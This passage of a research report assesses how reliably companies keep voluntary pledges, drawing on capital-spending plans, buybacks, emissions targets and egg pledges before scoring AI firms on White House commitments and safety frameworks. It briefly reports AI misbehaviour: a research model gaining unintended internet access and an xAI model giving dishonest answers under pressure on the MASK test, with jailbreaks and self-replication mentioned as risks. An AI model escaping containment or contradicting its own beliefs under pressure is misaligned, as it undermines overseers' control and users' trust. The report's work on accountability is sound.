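Nobody could have made the A$225 billion forecast in February 2026, because the 2025–26 total wasn't published until August. The latest ratio a forecaster could have estimated in February was for 2024–25. Companies first planned to spend about A$145 billion that year and ended up spending about A$189 billion, a ratio of 1.30, which gives a forecast of A$206 billion for 2026–27. The A$189 billion is derived from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *New capital expenditure down 3.6 per cent in June* (2026), which put the 2025–26 total 11.3 percent above the 2024–25 total.

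A longer record gives an even lower forecast of A$200 billion for 2026–27. CEIC's *Australia Private New Capital Expenditure* reports a median ratio of 1.265 for first plans from 1989 to 2020. The lowest ratio was 0.97, in 2013, and the highest was 1.59, in 2006. Applying those to the same plan gives A$154 billion and A$252 billion.

Even a rough correction is much better than none. In February 2026, firms expected to spend A$199.3 billion in 2025–26 and A$158.4 billion in 2026–27. Taken literally, these figures imply a fall of about 21 percent, but applying the median ratio gives a forecast of almost no change.

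The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Realisation Ratios in the Capital Expenditure Survey* (2013) tested five ways of forecasting the ratio of actual to planned spending, using years the methods had not been fitted to. The long-run average of past ratios generally forecast best. The other methods were the average of the last five years, the previous year's ratio, and two statistical models, one of which included a survey of business conditions.

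That result is a little surprising, because the ratio rises and falls with the economy. Firms underestimate how far they will cut spending in a downturn and how far they will raise it in an upswing. The Bureau of Statistics therefore stopped publishing projections based on a five-year average, which reflects conditions two and a half years earlier and smooths over turning points. But the Reserve Bank found that adding business conditions didn't improve its forecasts. Perhaps the changes that disrupt firms' plans only become visible after the survey, too late for forecasters to use.

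Forecasts based on the long-run average can also be far too low in a boom. For mining buildings in 2005–06, the forecast was less than half of what firms spent. The forecast for 2026–27 may also be too low, though by less. By November, firms' own figure had already passed the A$200 billion that the median ratio implied, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics attributed an earlier upward revision to continued investment in data centres and renewable energy.

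Firms in this survey mostly spend more than they say they will. The Reserve Bank suggests that they forget to include the replacement of worn-out equipment, and that small firms may report only spending they are fairly sure of. Juster's households also understated their chance of buying a car. A forecaster who assumed that intentions are always overstated would have adjusted both figures down when they needed to go up.

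Corrected plans don't always predict investment better than a simple extrapolation. They predicted mining investment in the national accounts more accurately than a forecast that assumed historical average growth. For other industries, the first three plans were no more accurate than such a forecast, though this may be partly because the survey's coverage of those industries is narrower.

A realisation ratio also doesn't measure how many firms kept to their plans. If two firms each plan to spend $100 million, and one spends nothing while the other spends $254 million, the ratio is 1.27 even though neither followed its plan. This matters a lot when predicting whether a particular company will do what it announced, though it hardly matters when forecasting national investment.

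### Announced share buybacks

In a share buyback, a company buys its own shares from investors. Most American companies do this through open-market programs, in which they announce how many shares they may buy and then buy gradually on the stock exchange. The announcement doesn't oblige them to buy any.

Companies that announce open-market share buybacks usually buy most of the shares they announce. *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (Stephens and Weisbach, 1998) studied 450 programs from 1981 to 1990 and found that companies acquired on average 74 to 82 percent of the announced shares within three years. The figure is a range because companies didn't have to report their purchases directly, and different estimation methods give different results.

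With an average of about 80 percent, the share of companies that completed their programs may be much lower, because some companies buy several times as many shares as they announced and others buy very few. Suppose two companies out of ten buy twice the announced number, three buy exactly that number and five buy a fifth of it. The average is 80 percent, but half the companies fall far short.

Stephens and Weisbach also found that companies bought back more shares after their share price had performed poorly and when they had more cash coming in. Both findings make sense if managers treat the announcement as an option to buy when the shares look cheap and the company can afford them. A forecaster would therefore want to know about the company's finances as well as its announcement.

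Disclosure seems to have improved follow-through on share buybacks. In 2004, American regulators began requiring companies to disclose how many shares they had bought back. After that, companies carried out their buyback programs faster and more completely, according to research summarized by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm. The rule didn't require companies to finish their programs, but it let investors see which ones hadn't followed through. Because the research compares the periods before and after the rule, other changes in the market could explain some of the difference, and the data for the earlier period is cruder.

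By analogy, if AI companies were required to report which internal tests they had run, more of them might keep their promises to test their models.

### Products that arrive late or never

Technology companies often announce a product and its release date long before it is ready. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, by Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, reports that 47 percent of these products came out more than three months late.

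This figure probably understates the problem, since the sample seems to include only products that eventually came out. In a 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, also cited by Wu and colleagues, companies had canceled more than 30 percent before completion. Many of those were probably internal projects that nobody had promised to customers, so we can't simply add the two rates.

To help outsiders judge announced release dates, Wu and colleagues collected data from managers in the computer hardware, software and telecommunications industries. They found that three kinds of factor together explain delays: whether the company wants to release the product on time, whether anyone can stop it from being late, and whether it can meet the date.

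A company may announce a product mainly to stop customers from switching to a rival, when its own engineers have barely started work on it. Once the competitive threat has passed, the company has less reason to deliver quickly. Boeing, for example, answered Airbus's plans for a giant airliner by announcing a stretched version of its 747. It then dropped that plan in favor of a smaller, near-supersonic aircraft, which it later put on hold.

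Bayus and his coauthors concluded that some software companies tried to discourage competitors by deliberately announcing products they couldn't deliver on time. The industry calls such products "vaporware".

According to Wu and colleagues, fear of hurting current sales, by contrast, pushes a company to release an announced product quickly, because customers who know that a better model is coming may stop buying the present one. Osborne Computer announced its next machine too early, sales of its existing machines dried up, and it filed for bankruptcy.

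Other businesses can also pressure a company to deliver on time. When an operating system is late, firms writing programs for it may have to make their budgets last 6 to 18 months longer or abandon their projects. They can retaliate by cooperating less or leaving, but only if they are large enough or have other ways to reach customers. Dominant companies must also worry about their reputations and antitrust regulators. Consistent with this, Bayus and his coauthors found that larger firms were less likely to be more than three months late.

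AI safety promises rarely have anyone like those software firms depending on them. If an AI company hires its auditor in March instead of December, no other business has to delay a product. But if a government agency or large customer made an audit a condition of its contract, it would have its own reasons to insist on the date.

Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed their release dates and found that announcing the delay reduced a company's market value by 5.25 percent on average, or about $119 million in 1991 dollars. Almost half of the software products were still late. Some of those companies may have been bluffing, but many must have tried to avoid the loss and failed. When the work is difficult, companies can often fail to keep sincere promises, even if they lose money as a result.

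### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Companies that announce targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions usually choose the targets themselves and face no penalty for missing them. In this respect, emissions targets resemble AI companies' voluntary commitments much more than release dates do.

Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025) studied 1,041 companies with targets due in 2020, using the companies' reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. Of these companies, 633 (61 percent) reported reaching their targets and 88 (about 8 percent) missed them. The other 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on their targets without giving a final result.

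The success rate depends heavily on how we treat the targets that disappeared:

- If all of them failed, the rate is 633/1,041, or 61 percent.
- If we leave them out, it is 633/721, or 88 percent.
- If all of them succeeded, it is 953/1,041, or 92 percent.

Leaving out the companies that didn't report a result assumes that they did as well as the others. That is unlikely, because a company that has met its target has good reason to say so. Some had innocent reasons for their silence, such as a merger or a new target that replaced the old one. The true success rate is probably between 61 and 88 percent, and closer to 61 if most of the silent companies missed their targets.

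Even the lower figure could overstate how committed the companies were. They set their own targets, and some may have chosen cuts they already expected to make. The pandemic also reduced travel and production in 2020, which probably helped some companies meet their targets.

The press reported the failures of only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Jiang and her coauthors found no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. But companies' media coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced the targets. This pattern worries people who forecast from incentives, because companies benefited from announcing targets without any detectable penalty for missing them.

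### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a program that committed every member to principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution. In its early years, the program set no explicit penalty for members that fell short.

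Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced its members' toxic emissions. They compared the emissions of members and other American chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for size and industry. Firms that polluted heavily for their industry were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

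King and Lenox examined whether members did better than similar firms that had promised nothing. This is arguably more useful to know than what share of members followed the codes, which they didn't measure.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found a similar result when they examined plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants owned by participating firms produced about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other firms.

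It is unclear why members would do worse. King and Lenox suggest that without sanctions, a program like this attracts firms that want its reputation but don't intend to do the work. Membership may also have eased the pressure on firms from regulators and neighbors. Either way, the results count against the view that stating a commitment generally improves conduct. They don't rule out an improvement when outsiders can check the promise, because a chemical plant's neighbors had no practical way to find out whether its owner was following the codes.

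### Cage-free egg pledges

Animal welfare groups have persuaded many food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. In 2015, McDonald's promised to do this in the United States and Canada within ten years. Many American restaurants and grocers then made similar pledges, most with deadlines in 2025 or 2026.

Animal advocates keep lists of companies' pledges to use only cage-free eggs and ask the companies about them. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of advocacy groups, reported in the mid-2020s that companies had fulfilled roughly nine in ten of the pledges whose deadlines had passed. A pledge generally counts as fulfilled when the company says all of its eggs are now cage-free. The coalition campaigns for these pledges and has an interest in showing that they work, but it also has a reason to expose companies that break them.

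The pledges due by then were not typical, because many of the largest American buyers had later deadlines and their record looks worse. McDonald's finished its American switch about two years early, but Kroger, one of the country's largest grocers, replaced its target of 100 percent by 2025 with one of about 70 percent by 2030. Walmart had made its 2025 target depend on supply, affordability and customer demand from the start, so it could miss the date without clearly breaking its pledge.

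National figures also suggest a large shortfall. The government estimates that around 40 percent of American laying hens were cage-free in 2024, when keeping all of the pledges would have required roughly 70 percent. The fulfillment rate counts a café chain's pledge the same as Walmart's, so it can be high while many millions of hens remain in cages.

The contrast between McDonald's and the grocers may come from who chooses the eggs. A restaurant chain decides what goes into its breakfasts, and eggs are a small part of the price. A grocer that stops selling cheap eggs may lose shoppers to competitors. Bird flu outbreaks also made all eggs scarce and expensive in several of these years, which probably made the pledges harder to keep. Some American states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some companies kept their pledges because the law required it.

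Campaigners could name a company that was behind schedule and protest outside its restaurants. That may explain why these pledges did better than the emissions targets, but the two differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

### Comparing these records with AI commitments

The figures in the table measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. One is a ratio of dollars, another is a share of products, and a third is a count of companies that say they succeeded.

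| Plan or pledge | Cases | Measure of success | Result | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to buy from a supplier again | 418 business customers, 1995–97 | Size of later purchases | Correlation of .06 to .12 | The question was about returning, not about quantity |
| Capital-spending plans | Australian totals for 32 years, 1989–2020 | Actual spending divided by first plan | Median of 1.27 | Hides firms that dropped their plans |
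| Share buybacks | 450 programs, 1981–90 | Share of announced purchases made within three years | 74–82% on average | Not a share of companies |
| Software release dates | 123 products, 1985–95 | Release no more than three months late | 53% | Seems to omit products that never came out |
| Emissions targets | 1,041 companies, due in 2020 | Company reports meeting its target | 61% met, 8% missed, 31% disappeared | Outcome unknown for almost a third |
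| Responsible Care | American chemical firms, 1987–96 | Faster improvement than non-members | Slower improvement | No fulfillment rate |
| Cage-free eggs | Pledges with deadlines passed by the mid-2020s | Company reports using only cage-free eggs | About 90% | Leaves out most of the largest American pledges |

The promise to hire an external auditor most resembles the cage-free pledges with the best record. It costs little compared with the company's revenue, it has a date, and a journalist can ask whether the company has done it. Keeping it also gives competitors no easy advantage, especially since five of the largest have made the same promise. The resemblance is weaker if companies refuse to name their auditors, because campaigners then can't see a failure and protest against it.

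Promises about a company's internal conduct, such as how carefully it tests models or protects their weights, look more like Responsible Care. Outsiders see the promise and perhaps a summary of the results, but they can't observe most of the work. Every company that signs can gain a good reputation, however much of the work it does. The chemical firms' record is a reason to put little trust in such promises unless someone independent checks whether companies keep them.

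Emissions targets are a reasonable comparison for commitments with distant deadlines that nobody is following closely. AI companies attract far more press attention than most of the 1,041 companies did, so a missed safety deadline is more likely to make the news. But many AI commitments have no final reporting date, and a company can let one lapse by never mentioning it again. It makes sense to decide in advance how to score a commitment if the company says nothing more about it.

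Software companies often misjudged how long their releases would take, even when a delay would lower their share price. A company that makes any promise requiring difficult technical work can make the same mistake. For example, it can sincerely intend to have a new safeguard ready by June but underestimate how long the work will take.

None of these cases is much like a pledge to pause. The grocers faced the most similar competitive pressure, since each risked losing customers by acting alone, and some of them weakened or missed their targets. But selling more expensive eggs is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a company's most important product. The evidence from late products suggests that investors would punish the delay, and the evidence from emissions targets suggests that they might not punish a broken pledge at all. If AI investors react the same way, they would push a company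 toward releasing the model.

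## How AI companies scored on the 2023 White House commitments

Sixteen companies eventually signed the 2023 White House commitments, so researchers can compare how different AI developers treated nearly the same promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, and the average score was 53 percent. No other study covers so many AI companies and promises in such detail, but its scores are a better measure of what companies published than of what they did.

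### Turning eight commitments into 480 scores

The White House text doesn't specify what a company must do to keep each commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore broke the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators taken from the original wording and scored 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. For the commitment on societal risks, for example, four indicators cover whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

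A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers used material that companies had published by the end of 2024, such as policies, blog posts and model cards (documents describing what a model can do and how the company tested it). They ignored leaks and press reports. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

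Two of the researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent. All four then settled the other 117 by discussion. They call the initial agreement "substantial", but two people answering at random would also agree about half the time. A common correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

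In the final scores, 53.3 percent of the answers are yes. If both scorers had said yes that often at random, they would have agreed on .533² + .467², or 50.2 percent, of the answers. They actually agreed on 75.6 percent, so kappa is (.756 − .502) ÷ (1 − .502), or about .51. This is roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which researchers usually call "moderate".

A typical company had about seven disputed indicators, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so its score could have varied over a range of about 24 points depending on how the group settled them. OpenAI's three-point lead over Anthropic therefore means very little, but the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for such disputes to explain.

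### Which companies scored highest

The companies earned 256 of the 480 points. The table gives their scores by when they signed.

| Signed | Companies and scores (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 44.6% |
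| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13.3% |

The six highest scorers were the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. They averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten.

Some of that gap is circular, because two of the indicators cover sharing information with other companies, and Wang and colleagues awarded those points largely for belonging to the forum. Without these two indicators, members score 73 percent and non-members 42 percent, so most of the gap remains.

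Forum membership and early signing are hard to separate as predictors because the forum's members are the first seven signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored 37 percent, much like the companies that signed later, which suggests membership is the better predictor. But Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so Inflection's low score may have little to do with being outside the forum.

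Neither signing first nor belonging to the forum explains why these companies scored higher. The first group had only two months' head start, and both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the first group's existing business practices. Forum members may have scored higher because the forum publishes technical reports meant to help them comply, or because companies that already employed many safety researchers were more likely both to join and to publish.

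### Which commitments companies kept

The average of 53 percent hides large differences between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 |
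| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% | 1 |

The sixteen companies kept 24 of their 128 commitments (eight each), or 19 percent, if keeping a commitment means meeting all its indicators. Nine of those 24 were automatic passes.

Eight of the automatic passes were for watermarking, or marking audio and images so that people can tell AI made them. Half of the companies had no flagship model that produced either, and Wang and colleagues gave each the full four points by default. The other eight averaged about 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the group behind the main industry standard for labeling content, so they were already working on the problem together.

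The ninth automatic pass, Palantir's, explains why Wang and colleagues report a model-weight security score of 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their text. Palantir received all three points in the released scores because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. The companies earned 11 of 48 points, or 22.9 percent, with Palantir's three included, and 8 of 48, or 17 percent, if Palantir gets zero. Leaving Palantir out is probably fairest and gives 8 of 45, or 18 percent. Model-weight security ranks last by any of these figures.

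Leaving out these 35 automatic points lowers the overall average from 53 to about 50 percent. It also widens the gap between forum members (74 percent) and the rest (34 percent), because most companies with automatic passes were outside the forum.

The low score for third-party reporting depends partly on how the promise is read. Companies promised either to reward people who report weaknesses in their AI, through bounties, contests or prizes, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Wang and colleagues scored the two options separately, so a company that did only one got 50 percent. If either is enough, as the wording suggests, eight of the sixteen companies kept the promise in full.

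All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned by agreeing to give the institute access to their models. This difference matters for the 2026 auditor promise, because a company can hire an auditor without showing the auditor much.

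### Disclosure and compliance

Public reporting is the only commitment that companies fulfill by publishing. A company that promised to report its safety tests but published nothing has broken that promise, whatever it did in private. The 64 percent score for public reporting is therefore a better measure of compliance than the overall score of 53 percent.

The companies published much more about what their models could do and how they could be used than about safety testing. All sixteen described their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models, and fifteen listed prohibited uses. Only five published evaluations of severe safety risks, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. The companies earned 86 percent of the points on the four indicators covering capabilities, limitations and uses, but 35 percent on the three covering safety evaluations, societal risks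 and adversarial testing. The average across all seven, 64 percent, would be much too optimistic as a forecast for a promise to publish safety tests.

For the other seven commitments, a zero may only mean that the company didn't disclose what it did. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no points for red-teaming, because it didn't say whether they covered the risks named in the commitment. Companies also have a good reason to be vague about how they protect model weights, since the details could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

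The companies' own accounts were more favorable than their scores. In November 2024, all of the original signatories except Inflection gave Miller details of their progress for *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (2024). They said they tested their latest systems both internally and externally before release, but Wang and colleagues gave Amazon and Microsoft no point for external red-teaming. Either the two companies hadn't properly documented their external tests, or they counted something as external testing that the researchers didn't.

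Scores can also be too high. Where the wording was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company's other actions worked against the goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The researchers also had to decide which models the promises covered. The first signatories' promises covered only models stronger than any then released. The companies that joined in September 2023 signed a different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), which covered models stronger than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues looked at the flagship model of every company in both groups. For Microsoft, they chose Phi-4, a deliberately small model that the first version arguably doesn't cover.

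### What journalists found after a year

In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. Wang and colleagues consider this largely consistent with their own results. The main difference is public reporting, which received the second-highest score in their study, though much of that score comes from the easy indicators.

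Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also written for the first anniversary, was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often in weak ways. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk listed in the commitments. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a first step toward self-replication.

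The later scores match Stein-Perlman's assessment of testing, since only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering all the named risks. They differ on bug bounties. Stein-Perlman said OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for third-party reporting. OpenAI may have improved its program in the second half of 2024, or Wang and colleagues may have scored more leniently.

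OpenAI also got full marks for red-teaming. But Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. The score doesn't contradict that report, because Wang and colleagues assessed a later model, o1. They scored whether a company tested its model and for which risks, so a company could earn every point and still test too quickly to catch a serious problem, or launch regardless of the results.

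### Testing conduct directly

*How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* describes an outsider's February 2024 review of what companies did as well as what they published. The review covered every signatory except Apple, which hadn't signed yet. The reviewer looked at how each company accepted reports of flaws in its products and models, and sent test reports to see whether the process worked.

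Most companies scored poorly. A company that listed a contact email and replied to messages would have scored 17 out of 20, enough to place in the top five. The companies knew how to make themselves reachable, since the author found an email address for every company's press office within minutes.

The table compares these results with the scores from Wang and colleagues. For Google, it uses the parent company's 20 points and leaves out Google DeepMind's separate score of 18.

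| Group | Average score from published documents | Average score in the reporting test |
|---|---|---|
| Forum members (including two that joined in May 2024) | 74% | 13.8 out of 20 |
| Other companies | 41% | 8.7 out of 20 |
| First signatories | 69% | 14.1 out of 20 |
| Second group | 45% | 7.8 out of 20 |

Forum members and early signatories also scored higher on the reporting test, so their advantage probably doesn't come only from publishing more. But the averages don't predict individual companies' scores well. Amazon, a forum member, got 6 of 20 points, while Nvidia, which is not a member, got all 20 and had an exceptionally clear way to report problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave Nvidia zero for third-party reporting. Both scores can be right, because Wang and colleagues' indicators are about bounties, while the test was about whether someone could report a flaw and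 get an answer.

Across the 15 companies, the correlation between the test results and the Wang scores for third-party reporting is about .44. With so few companies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to .75. The two assessments are also ten months apart, so some companies may have changed their processes in between.

The factors that predict good conduct may differ from those that predict disclosure. Companies were most willing to publish what their customers wanted to read. In the reporting test, they did much better on ordinary cybersecurity flaws than on flaws in models, and those that handled both through the same process scored higher. This resembles the finding that consumers are more likely to use a new product when they attach it to an existing habit. A forecaster predicting whether a company will act on a promise should therefore check both how much it has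 published and whether it already has a team doing similar work.

### Later assessments

Nobody appears to have scored all eight commitments again using documents from after 2024. The Brennan Center (2025) asked companies directly, writing to Amazon in December 2024 for a statement on its progress toward the White House commitments and a separate accord on AI in elections. Asking can uncover work a company never published, but it relies on the company to describe its own record.

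The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, regularly grades companies, including some that never signed the commitments, on a broader set of safety practices. In its July 2026 index, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The same three companies scored highest on the White House commitments, which suggests that the top of the ranking is fairly stable across different assessments.

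An earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so only after journalists revealed that the policy contained very restrictive terms about criticizing the company. This is another reason to be careful with disclosure as a measure, since the scandal would have raised OpenAI's transparency score.

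### The missing baseline

Even a perfect record of what companies did by the end of 2024 wouldn't show how much of it they did because of the commitments. At the start, the law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* pointed out that the companies would already be red-teaming their models before release, and *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that they might already be following most of the commitments. OpenAI had published a long account of outside experts' tests of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed. If promises mostly describe existing practice, as we would expect from the argument about easy treaties, a high score is weak evidence that a company will do something new and difficult because it promised to.

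Researchers could estimate a baseline by applying the same 30 indicators to what each company had published before July 2023, and to similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues didn't do this, but they recommend that six months after making a commitment, each company report what it has done, partly to show whether the company changed anything.

Apple scored 13 percent. It signed a year after the first group and had only five months to act before the scoring ended, so its low score might mean that companies do little until they have signed and had time to follow through. But Apple is also unusually secretive, and it might have published just as little if it had signed in 2023.

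## How AI companies have kept, missed or rewritten their safety frameworks

The White House commitments mostly describe work that a company can do at any time, such as running a bug bounty. Safety frameworks also contain conditional promises, which apply only if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Few of those conditions have been met, so the evidence consists of individual cases. These cases are also a skewed sample, because companies announce the promises they keep and watchdogs publicize the ones they think a company has broken.

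### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

Ten of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so by December 2025. Some, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published days before the February 2025 summit in France, so the summit deadline probably helped. xAI had only a draft by then, and it was mostly placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, which Gallagher counts as six months late. At most nine of the sixteen companies, or 56 percent, therefore had a usable framework on time.

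The six companies that missed the deadline were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, two years after signing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. Researchers scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of each of the others would have scored 54 percent, so most could do much better without inventing new practices. A low score doesn't mean that a company has broken a promise, but the researchers found many commitments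 too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would decide or to tell afterward whether it had kept them.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

Until 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 protections for a model that could, for example, significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons.

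Anthropic first applied those protections to Claude Opus 4, announced on 22 May 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The company added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow a thief because the weights are a very large file.

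In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic described applying the protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it hadn't determined that the model had crossed the threshold. But its policy also required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic couldn't show to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company no longer felt able to make a good enough case that the risk was low. By his account, the policy required the new protections, and Anthropic complied.

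Anthropic complied with a security standard that it had loosened eight days before the launch. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", whom the company didn't have to be able to stop from stealing the weights. On 14 May 2025 it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic kept its promise as reworded, but outsiders can't tell whether it met the old standard because they don't know how well its systems would have stopped a skilled employee. Karnofsky wrote that some people had understood the goal to include stopping such employees, which he considered unrealistic in the time available.

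The promise also seems to have changed Anthropic's behavior. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models this hard to misuse without something very much like the policy. The work needed help from many teams with different managers and priorities, and a public goal gave its coordinators a reason to insist on that help. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the safeguards, and when staff later proposed changing them, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

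This is unusually direct evidence that stating a commitment changes later conduct, although it comes from Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies. He isn't sure that the result justified all the effort. When Anthropic (2026) announced its 2026 policy, it described the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable, so the episode is weak evidence about promises that would seriously hurt the business.

Anthropic's log also contains smaller promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each later model that was clearly more capable. It published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the policy didn't require one. By 2 April it had also met two of the goals it published on 24 February, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. Launching them is much easier than completing them.

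In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its safety policy during the policy's first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Since Anthropic disclosed a delay of only three days, it is probably not hiding many similar lapses. But it responded by extending the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

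### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's framework probably did not require either pause. The version METR quotes requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. A required pause would therefore follow a finding that a model had reached that level without adequate safeguards. The September pause instead followed a containment failure, though such a failure could also reveal inadequate safeguards around a model already at that level. The August pause, which covered only part of the company's training, is even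 harder to match to the rule.

If the pauses were voluntary, they can't count as kept promises, so someone who looked only at framework compliance would leave them out. They are still useful to a forecaster because they show that a leading developer will briefly stop some of its most valuable work while its competitors carry on.

### Promises that companies missed or disputed

#### xAI's limit on dishonesty

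xAI's August 2025 framework contained one of the most precise promises any AI company has made. The company would not deploy a model that gave dishonest answers more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true when it is under pressure to do so. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent.

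xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher, whose organization, the Midas Project, tracks AI companies' safety policies, answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that carries out tasks on its own. xAI's defense would be convincing if its framework had exempted coding models from the start. If the company can add an exemption when a model fails, the limit tells a forecaster very little.

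xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just under the limit. This could mean that the limit had begun to influence how xAI trained its models, or it could be luck.

We know about this breach because the promise had a number in it. Counting known breaches therefore makes companies with precise promises look worse than companies with vague ones.

#### Google's Deep Think update

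Google's framework commits the company to evaluate risks again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini 3 model reason for longer. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

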